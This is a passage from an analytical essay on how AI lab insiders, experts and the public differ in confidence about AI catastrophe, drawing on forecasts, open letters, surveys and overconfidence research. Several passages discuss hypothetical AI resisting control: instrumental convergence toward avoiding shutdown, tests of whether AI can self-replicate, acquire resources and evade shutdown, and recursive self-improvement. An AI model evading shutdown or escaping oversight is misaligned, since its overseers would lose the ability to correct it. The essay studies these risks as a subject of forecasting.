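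Isaac Held, a climate modeller, answered in the comments. During El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, both the models and the observations show the upper air warming more than the surface, as simple physical theory predicts. Held argued that there was no obvious physical reason to expect slower warming to behave differently, so the suspicion of the temperature records did not come from blind faith in the models. Whether or not he was right about the records, he had an argument that a reader of the summary would have missed. An outsider who knows only that a modeller trusts the model over a measurement can't tell whether that trust comes from attachment to the model or from knowledge.

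Institutions do often seem to be attached to particular models. *Mind the hubris* (2022) measured how strongly they stick to one of the global models of water, vegetation and land surface. Several were very strongly attached, and their favourites stayed the same over the years. Much of this could be because an institution that has trained staff and written code for one model would lose that investment by switching. It could therefore keep the model without anyone believing that it is right. But people who use one model for a whole career have fewer chances to find out what it misses.

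### Laboratory staff as builders and users

Lahsen's point about telling producers from users applies to frontier laboratories at least as well as to climate science. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in only four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. Engineers building the next model therefore depend on the current one all day, so they need to trust it as users do, even though they have a producer's reasons to doubt it.

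The work also has many sites, and people at different sites can disagree about which measurements to believe. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called SWE-bench a reliable proxy for general coding ability. In this benchmark, models fix real faults in software. OpenAI had concluded in February that SWE-bench Verified, a selected version of the benchmark, no longer measured coding ability well. Its audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that most of the often-failed problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. Clark acknowledged that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the overall trend.

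The claim that producers can be blind to faults is harder to apply to AI risk. If attachment to their own work makes builders overconfident, it should make them too sure that the model works and that their safeguards will hold. It gives them no obvious reason to expect their work to end in disaster. Lahsen's study therefore fits laboratory staff who dismiss the risk better than those who warn about it. Overconfidence may still partly explain the warnings, because someone who overrates what the next model can do will probably also overrate the harm it can do.

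### How sure insiders said they were

Clark's forecast is unusually exact. He put the chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He gave 30 per cent for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. If his figure for 2028 is exactly 60 per cent, there is a 40 per cent chance that it happens later or never, and if 2027 passes without such a model, the chance of one in 2028 is about 43 per cent.

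Clark's forecast is bold in what it predicts, but at 60 per cent he is as unsure of it as the engineer in the invented missile example. In its favour, he cites a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of scientific papers, on which the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Against it, he cites a test in which AI systems had to improve small language models. The best scored between 25 and 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for human researchers. He also thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas.

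He is more confident about what a failed forecast would mean. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he thinks this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm". That leaves little room for the possibility that the work takes a few years longer.

Clark's 60 per cent is also not a p(doom). He does worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its developers intend. In his example, an alignment method is 99.9 per cent accurate and each generation of AI builds the next, so the accuracy falls to about 61 per cent after 500 generations. But he made up the 99.9 per cent for illustration, and readers who wanted the probability of catastrophe would have to supply several estimates of their own.

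In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This date is a target rather than a forecast, and a company may set a target that it has an even chance of missing, because an ambitious date motivates staff and impresses investors. Clark gave his own event a 30 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, only three months before OpenAI's date. The two events are not identical, since a system could do a researcher's job without being able to build its successor alone. Still, OpenAI's target is not evidence that people in the industry are confident of meeting it.

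Amodei's warnings are harder to put a number on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage without quick and intelligent intervention. This warning is conditional, so someone who thinks the intervention will probably happen could also give it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress between companies and cooperating globally. The statement about self-improvement describes the present and the proposals are precautions, so neither is a forecast of catastrophe.

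The largest collective statement by insiders is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. It launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Amodei and Clark signed it. Fortune (2026) reported that other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

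The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which Fortune summarises as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. That request is more limited than a prediction of disaster, which readers could easily infer from so many signatures. In the letter's opening, reprinted in the newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that a better future "is not guaranteed", that the companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that the effect on progress is hard to predict.

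Signing such a letter doesn't show how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 3 per cent could sign, because 3 per cent is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, and so could someone who puts it at 80 per cent. Others might sign because they have no estimate. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want there to be a way to slow or stop AI development. If anything, its wording suggests that the signers are unsure what will happen, which would fit the left-hand side of MacKenzie's curve.

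### Four explanations of insiders' confidence

Some insiders may still be surer than most outsiders that AI will soon do its own research, or that it will be dangerous. They may have seen evidence from models that the public has not. Their employers may have hired people who already believed these things. They may have money or a career at stake, or they may have spent so long among colleagues who agree that the opposing view no longer seems plausible. Studying people who change jobs would help distinguish these explanations.

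| Why insiders might be confident | When someone joins a laboratory | After the person leaves | When the person moves to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Confidence changes once the person sees unreleased models | It stays put at first, but the person learns nothing new until the company releases more | It changes if the rival's unreleased models are better or worse |
| Recruitment of believers | It hardly changes, because the belief came before the job | It hardly changes | It hardly changes, and people pick employers who share their view |
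| Money or career | Public claims start to suit the employer straight away | Public claims change when the person no longer has shares or a job to protect | Praise moves to the rival's models |
| Immersion | Confidence drifts towards the colleagues' view over months or years | It drifts back slowly | It drifts towards the new colleagues' view |

The explanations for insiders' confidence matter because only private evidence gives outsiders a special reason to defer to them. People who believed before they joined may have had good arguments, but outsiders can judge those arguments themselves, and taking the job doesn't strengthen them. Money and immersion are reasons to discount insiders' claims.

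Clark says he based his forecast mainly on public information, such as scientific papers and the products that companies have released. He may have been influenced by things he could not mention, but by his own account he was much like a well-read outsider. Some of the public information came from his own company, Anthropic, which reported that its models could make a small training program run 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, according to the same report. Anyone can read those figures, but readers who did not run the test are in the same position as the missile planner.

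The recruitment explanation is plausible for Anthropic. A May 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios described it as a laboratory "whose identity is wrapped around warning the world about AI risk". A company like that will attract people who are already worried, so their worry after joining is not evidence that they learned anything alarming there. The signatures from Google and Meta are harder to explain by one company's reputation, although worried people may well look for work at any frontier laboratory. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of each company's staff signed, and the signatories were self-selected.

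Money could push people in either direction. A researcher who is also an entrepreneur gains from strong claims about what AI will do, and critics suspect that warnings can help a company too. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay also read as a positioning statement. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha rejects the familiar charge that he is protecting his market position or trying to slow his competitors. She sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Both infer his motives from the essay, which isn't enough evidence to establish them.

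A better guide is how much a person risks or gives up by making a statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may be needed, but none thinks it can slow down alone. An executive who calls for everyone to slow down together gives up little until governments act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees probably took little risk by signing it.

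An earlier letter was riskier to sign. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Financial interest is a poor explanation for a warning that could get its signers fired or sued. But 13 people are a tiny share of the workforce, and those with the strongest fears had the most reason to sign. The agreements also make it hard to learn much from people who leave, because those who keep quiet may be satisfied or afraid of breaking a contract.

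Immersion is the explanation closest to Lahsen's fortress. It is hard to separate from private evidence because people who work together see the same unreleased models and hear the same opinions. A laboratory's lawyers and recruiters could serve as a comparison if they eat lunch with the researchers but have no access to those models. If they were as confident as the researchers, private evidence could not be the whole explanation. Asking them again after a year would help show whether they arrived with the belief or picked it up from colleagues.

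The letters and forecasts of 2026 record opinions at a single time, so they can't show how anyone's opinion changed on joining or leaving an AI company. A survey could show this by asking the same people for the probability of the same event before, during and after their employment. Researchers could also use model releases to test whether private evidence explains the difference between the estimates of staff and outsiders. If it does, the estimates should move closer together after a release, when outsiders can see much of what the staff saw during months of using the model.

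## The view that confidence follows camp, not distance

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Both are about as close to the technology's origins as anyone alive. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which lists experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, puts LeCun at 0 per cent and Hinton at about 50. If distance from the research determined how sure people are, it would be odd for LeCun to be certain and Hinton so unsure.

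Hinton and LeCun may differ because they belong to different camps, groups of people who share a general picture of AI and often share colleagues, friends and reading as well. On this view, people's confidence comes from their camp and has little to do with distance. MacKenzie's curve already mixes camp with distance, since allegiance puts people at its far end.

If confidence depends on distance, a listener deciding whom to believe should ask how much of the testing each speaker has seen. If it depends on camp, it is more useful to know what each speaker thought before seeing any of it.

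### Four claims about AI

Arguments about AI risk are usually about one of four claims: that a present model is reliable, that AI will have a certain ability by a certain date, that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't. Nobody is equally close to the evidence on all four.

Claims about reliability are the most like claims about missile accuracy. A junior evaluator who ran the reliability tests is closer to the evidence than a famous computer scientist who didn't.

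Evidence about dates is more scattered. An engineer at a frontier laboratory may know how good the next model is, but not how many chips the company will be able to buy in three years. A chip supplier has a better idea of future orders but may never have seen a model evaluation.

A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on AI becoming capable enough, acquiring harmful aims or falling into the wrong hands, getting past whatever safeguards exist, and having the physical means to do enormous damage. A virologist knows more than an AI engineer about whether a disease could kill everyone, and a former defence official knows more about how governments react in an emergency. Each is close to one part of the forecast and far from the rest, so there is no single place where knowledge of the whole forecast is produced.

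People can conclude that catastrophe won't happen from a single belief. Someone who is sure that AI will never be capable enough to cause one doesn't need an opinion about safeguards, and someone who trusts the safeguards can accept any forecast of capability. Both would call the risk negligible, though they might disagree about almost everything else. Others reject both the claim that catastrophe will happen and the claim that the risk is negligible. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, for example, thinks that it probably won't happen but that the risk is far from negligible.

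### Placing five public figures

Hinton's recent statements fit neither confident claim. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he thought it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 per cent, but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. In October he gave 10 to 20 per cent over the next few decades. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on that interview, says he denied predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could happen. These figures are well below the 50 per cent on the 2025 list, so a single number is a poor guide to what he thinks.

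He was responding to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. A month earlier, Huang had complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research, and that it was not scientific just because a scientist had said it.

People inside the laboratories also warned about the risk from AI that September. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, called Coxon "correct" and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems.

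The most extreme estimates are older. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) cites a 2024 post in which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent. For LeCun, Field cites a 2023 post and records his estimate as below 1 per cent, describing it as effectively zero.

| Person | Stated view | Close to | Further from | Why the placing is disputable |
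|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction | The basic methods, which he helped to develop | Unreleased models, since he left Google in 2023 | He gives a number but says it is not a prediction |
| Yann LeCun | Almost no chance of catastrophe | The basic methods, and years of research at Meta | Other companies' unreleased models | He favours a different kind of AI from language models, which could make him a rival as well as a producer |
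| Jensen Huang | Hinton's number has no scientific basis | Chips and the demand for them | Tests of how models behave | Someone can reject a number without thinking the risk negligible |
| Evan Hubinger | Coxon is right, and there is no plan yet for superintelligence | Alignment research on Anthropic's models | How governments and other companies will act | He may agree about the danger without agreeing about the date |
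| Roman Yampolskiy | 99 per cent chance of catastrophe | Theoretical arguments about controlling AI | The training of frontier models | It is unclear whether theory counts as producing knowledge about AI |

Hinton could go almost anywhere on MacKenzie's curve. He helped produce the methods, which puts him on the left. He is also a user. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) describes how he gave GPT a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and it designed and ran the experiments in minutes. The work would once have taken him a week. He also sounds estranged from the companies. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report, quotes him as saying that he doesn't trust Sam Altman at all, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks and don't care. But he also said he didn't consider himself a doomer and that AI could still bring a bright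 future. An analyst who already knew Hinton's opinion could choose whichever position on the curve seemed to predict it.

Camp raises the same problem as the entrepreneur's role in Brown and Michael's study. A person's camp can explain their opinion only if it shows up in something besides that opinion, such as what they believe about other matters or whose judgement they trust.

### Beliefs that go together

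Field looked for the first of these signs. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported the survey.

The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He calls this outlook "AI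 as uncontrollable agent".

Someone could expect AIs to have their own goals and still trust the off switch, so the fact that these beliefs tend to go together is some evidence that people adopt an outlook as a whole. But it doesn't show that there are two separate camps, because a smooth spread of opinion from calm to worried would produce the same correlations. Field reports that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, and they don't fit neatly into either camp.

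Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and only the safety researchers differed much. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the academics averaged 3.27, the industry staff 3.57 and the safety researchers 1.57. On whether we can always turn AIs off, the averages were 2.93, 2.71 and 1.29, in the same order. Industry staff presumably work closer to commercial models than most academics do, but this made little difference to their answers. These results fit the camp view, but they also fit the view that safety researchers are closest to the evidence about dangerous behaviour.

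The comparison is also very fragile. Every average that Field gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The averages don't show how sure anyone was, either. A group would average 3 if everyone in it were undecided, or if it were split evenly between firm believers and firm sceptics.

Field then compared people's concern with their knowledge of safety research. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means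 that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AIs that are more capable than people. Of those who knew that term, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. It is at least as plausible that worry leads to knowledge, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about safety and learn the vocabulary. A sceptic could also point out that the safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so each side was better informed about the evidence it considered important.

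In one part of the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary magazine article about AI, and then asked for the ratings again. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This fits the camp view, although a few minutes' reading adds very little knowledge, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

### Eight weeks of argument between the camps

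The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave the two sides much longer. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the collaboration.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had earlier put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. Nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two, and two were experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them. The median sceptic spent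 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

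Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap stayed so wide. By the end, each group could state the other's main arguments much as the other group did. Some of the two groups' arguments had the same form. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and a concerned participant said that avoiding it would require many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on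 average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5 per cent.

The reduction is small partly because the calculation weights each answer by how likely the participants thought it was. The median sceptic would raise the probability of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, if METR found these abilities, but gave that finding only a 1 per cent chance. Sceptics also can't consistently think a large increase is likely, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1 per cent can see at most a 10 per cent chance of ending up above 1 per cent. The 5 per cent figure therefore shows that neither side expected much to be settled by 2030, but not that sceptics would ignore alarming evidence.

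The best evidence for camps is whom the participants trusted. For the sceptics, the most informative near-term question was whether the median superforecaster would, by 2030, put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three out of five prominent alignment researchers would halve their own estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic wouldn't move. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that the participants expected their peers to change their minds only if something important had come to light. Even so, the sceptics apparently didn't expect alignment researchers to be good judges of what was important.

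The camps had similar expectations of AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. They differed most about how soon the danger would come. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Camp therefore predicted people's views on catastrophe this century much better than their views on AI's abilities.

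Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind how often less intelligent species died out after more intelligent ones arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly sorts the differences between "doomers" and "boomers" on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. If camps consist of shared premises, a listener can examine the premises and ignore the camps. But the confidence of ten members may be little better evidence than the confidence of one if a camp is mainly a group of people who trust one another.

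The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap can't show how divided experts are in general. They also did not compare people who build models with people further from that work. Someone who gives an extreme estimate isn't always very sure of it. One sceptic called long-term forecasts of this kind "very unreliable" and said even a 1 per cent risk was high.

### Whether people's positions create the camps

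A supporter of the trough can reply that people join camps because of where they work. Their position would then shape their allegiance, which would shape their confidence, making camp one step in MacKenzie's mechanism. Yampolskiy (2021) similarly argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that AI developers find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, because their careers, reputations and stock options depend on developing it without obstruction.

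Yampolskiy is himself a partisan, and he compares the industry to tobacco companies that denied the harm of smoking. His argument also fits badly with Hubinger, who works for a frontier laboratory and says publicly that it has no plan for superintelligence. If Hubinger's view is explained by the fact that a safety researcher's career depends on there being a danger, the same explanation applies to Yampolskiy. Laboratories may also recruit people who are already worried, in which case their allegiance came before the job. Hinton said that he left Google so that he could talk freely about the risks, so his job had evidently affected what he said, though it may not have affected what he believed.

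Camp might also determine which way people lean, while distance determines how firmly. Among the worried, an evaluator might then put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent and a commentator at 90. Among the unworried, an engineer might say 2 per cent and a columnist zero. Neither Field nor Rosenberg and colleagues can rule this out, because they didn't compare the confidence of people in the same camp but at different distances.

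A better survey would recruit people from both camps at several distances, such as evaluators, programmers who use the models every day, and commentators. It would assign people to camps by asking whose change of mind they would follow, rather than by their p(doom). Everyone would then estimate the probability of the same event by the same date and give the range of estimates they thought reasonable. If only camp matters, evaluators and commentators in the same camp should give equally narrow ranges. If distance also matters, evaluators in both camps should give wider ranges than commentators in the same camp.

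Such a survey still couldn't show whether the position or the allegiance came first. Finding out would require choosing at random who gets close to the evidence. For example, a laboratory could ask its engineers to volunteer for six months in the team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, fill the places by lottery, and survey all the volunteers before and after. Because of the lottery, the engineers who got a place should start out much like those who did not. If the opinions of those who got a place then moved towards the testing team's, position would be producing allegiance, though it might do so through the test results or the new colleagues. If they stayed on the same side but gave wider ranges, distance would be affecting their certainty but not their camp. If nothing changed, the camp view would look much stronger, at least for people who had already picked a side.

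## The view that a little knowledge makes people overconfident

Some psychologists think confidence grows faster than knowledge early in learning, so people who know a little are more overconfident than people who know nothing or people who know a great deal. They would expect a journalist who has covered AI for three months and an engineer three months into a first job at a frontier laboratory to both be too sure of themselves, just because both have learned a lot in a short time. They would expect this even though the two stand at different distances from the work and may belong to different camps.

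This view differs from the better-known Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour tended to overestimate how well they had done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes their explanation, which was that people need the same skills to do well and to notice whether they are doing well. That would make the least skilled people the most overconfident. In the view discussed here, complete beginners are modest and become overconfident after learning a little.

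### Expert users and laboratory novices

The learning account can produce a curve much like MacKenzie's if users usually know a moderate amount and producers know the most. Both accounts then predict that users will be too sure. A planner who assigned warheads to silos, for example, presumably knew a fair amount about missiles, but less than the engineers did. MacKenzie points to the doubts that never reached the planner, while a psychologist would say the planner had learned enough to form a picture of how missiles work but not enough to see where it was wrong.

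The far end of MacKenzie's curve has critics like Goldwater, while the far end of the learning curve has modest people who have barely thought about the subject.

Two kinds of people would help to tell the accounts apart. One is a programmer who has used language models daily for years and reads the technical papers, but has never trained or tested a model for a laboratory. MacKenzie's curve places this programmer among the confident users, but if the learning account is right, long experience should have corrected most of the early overconfidence. The other is a graduate who joined an evaluation team six weeks ago. On MacKenzie's curve, this graduate should have strong doubts because they work where the knowledge is produced, whereas on the learning account they should be overconfident because they have only recently started learning.

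A supporter of MacKenzie could reply that six weeks is too short to have watched many tests go wrong. The researchers who worked on pig organs also took years to lose their optimism. This is reasonable, but it makes experience part of the explanation, so the expert programmer is the better test.

### What happened to people learning about zombie diseases

The most direct evidence comes from the six studies in Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2017). In four of them, participants learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. Each symptom only made a disease more or less likely, so participants had to learn over many cases how much weight to give it.

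The participants did not start out overconfident, but after only a few cases their confidence shot up well ahead of their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble". The participants had been too eager to form theories about the diseases, and their theories were full of errors. When later cases contradicted these theories, confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. Then confidence began to rise again.

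The other two studies looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. People's ratings of their own financial literacy rose steeply among young adults, levelled off among older ones and rose again late in life. Their actual financial knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout adulthood.

People could form theories of AI in the same way. After trying a chatbot on five tasks, a person may conclude that it can't reason if it fails at two, or that it soon won't need people if it succeeds at all five. Even less experience may be enough to make people more confident. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* reports that some people without flying experience had a degree of confidence that they could land a plane in an emergency, and that a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane made people more confident. A short clip of an impressive robot, or of a chatbot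 making a silly mistake, might similarly make people more confident in their opinions about AI.

But the second rise in confidence makes it harder to use these experiments to support the certainty trough, which requires the most experienced people to be in doubt. Sanchez and Dunning's experienced learners grew more confident again, with somewhat better reason than before.

### How Lackner's team counted wrong answers

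Simone Lackner and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They compared people with different amounts of scientific knowledge, rather than following the same people as they learned. The team used four large surveys from Europe and the United States, covering 30 years, according to *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese research institute that led the work.

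The surveys asked people to answer "true", "false" or "don't know" to statements about science. The team measured overconfidence as the ratio of wrong answers to "don't know" answers. For example, someone who wrongly said that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria could have answered "don't know", so their answer suggests they thought they knew. An advantage of this measure is that people don't have to rate their own confidence or compare themselves with others. By this measure, overconfidence peaked among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science.

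An earlier version of the analysis shows the shape of the curve. Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, used 84,469 interviews from 34 countries, conducted between 1989 and 2005, with 13 questions on science. They let *k* stand for the share of questions that a person answered correctly and fitted a curve for confidence, *c*:

*c* ≈ −*k*² + 2*k* + 0.1

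If *c* is the share of questions that people tried to answer, those with no correct answers tried about 10 per cent and got all of those wrong. Those who got half the questions right tried about 85 per cent, so they got about 35 per cent wrong and said "don't know" to the other 15 per cent. The coefficients are rounded, and the formula gives impossible values above 100 per cent near the top of the range, but it describes the lower half well enough to show the pattern. Confidence grew faster than knowledge in all 34 countries.

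The formula also shows that confidence never falls as knowledge rises. The people who knew most about science said "don't know" least often, and justifiably so. Only the excess of confidence over knowledge peaks at intermediate levels of knowledge. A graph of uncertainty would therefore slope down all the way from the least knowledgeable people to the most knowledgeable, with no trough.

A trough could still appear on a subject where learning more does not bring people much closer to a firm answer. Experts would have good reason to stay unsure, and people with a little knowledge would be the most certain. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe is such a subject, since some who have studied it for years think the answer is clear.

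One of the attitude statements was "For me, in my daily life, it is not important to know about science." Among people who agreed or disagreed with it, agreement fell steadily as knowledge rose. The peak in the middle appeared only when Francisco and colleagues also counted people who had no opinion, many of whom knew very little. People with a little knowledge were therefore more willing to take a side than people with almost none, but those who took a side were no more hostile to science than their less knowledgeable counterparts. Similarly, in polls about AI, a rise in strong opinions among the moderately informed might only mean that fewer of them answer "don't know".

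### Why a guesser can look moderately informed

Guessing on a true-or-false test can seriously distort Lackner's measure. Suppose two people know nothing about science. One answers "don't know" to all 13 questions and scores zero, with no wrong answers. The other guesses every time and, on average, gets half the answers right and half wrong. The guesser then counts as having intermediate knowledge and a lot of overconfidence, though the two differ only in their willingness to guess.

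Guessing could explain a large part of the curve. If every wrong answer were a coin-flip guess, there would be about one lucky right answer for each wrong one. People with 50 per cent right and 35 per cent wrong would then know only about 15 per cent of the answers, which is closer to ignorance than to the middle of the scale. This probably overstates the amount of guessing, because many people sincerely believe that antibiotics kill viruses, and the measure should count sincere errors like that. The survey answers alone can't distinguish sincere errors from guesses.

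The curve has to fall at its upper end because someone who gets 12 of 13 answers right can have at most one wrong.

The 2023 study partly addressed these objections. According to LIP, the team ran a new survey with two direct measures of confidence, and again found that confidence grew faster than knowledge. The researchers also warned that their measure might not work for other subjects, or in surveys that penalize wrong answers heavily. Penalties matter because people guess more freely when wrong answers aren't penalized. The researchers did not claim that intermediate knowledge causes overconfidence.

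### Strong opinions in both directions

In 2022, Nicholas Light, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked whether people who reject a scientific consensus think they know more than they do. PsyPost (2022) reports that in one of their studies, 1,173 American adults could bet money on their own knowledge. Those who most opposed the consensus were more willing to bet, although they tended to know less. Climate change was an exception to the general pattern.

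In Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, Light says that teaching hasn't worked very well as a way to win over people who are overconfident in their anti-scientific views. People who think they already understand a subject have little reason to learn more about it.

However, knowledge tests can count opponents' disagreement as ignorance. Francisco and colleagues point out that a strong opponent of vaccines may know what scientists believe but refuse to give it as the true answer. This problem would be much worse for AI risk, where there is no consensus comparable to the one on vaccines and so no agreed way to tell who the dissenters are.

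Other results point in the opposite direction. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that genetically modified food is safe and that humans cause global warming. So people who feel they understand an issue may agree with scientists or oppose them.

In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023), Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They asked 2,051 British adults how far they agreed that people exaggerate the benefits of genetic science and that those in charge of it can't be trusted. The respondents also rated their own understanding of science and took a 12-question true-or-false test.

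People at both extremes thought they understood the science better than people in the middle did. Attitude strength correlated with self-rated understanding at 0.24 for the question about trust and 0.30 for the question about exaggeration. Only 47 people were in the most distrustful group and 29 in the group most convinced of exaggeration, so Fonseca and colleagues repeated the analysis 10,000 times on samples with equal numbers from each group. This U-shaped pattern appeared in nearly all of them. Only the most positive group scored well enough on the knowledge test to justify its confidence.

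This is the most useful study for thinking about doom and dismissal, because the U-shape does not depend on which side is right. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone and someone certain that it is harmless might both feel that they understand AI unusually well. But the effect is modest. The U-shaped curve accounted for only 7 to 9 per cent of the variation in self-rated understanding, so plenty of people with strong attitudes didn't think they understood much, and plenty of moderates thought they did.

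### The statistical objection

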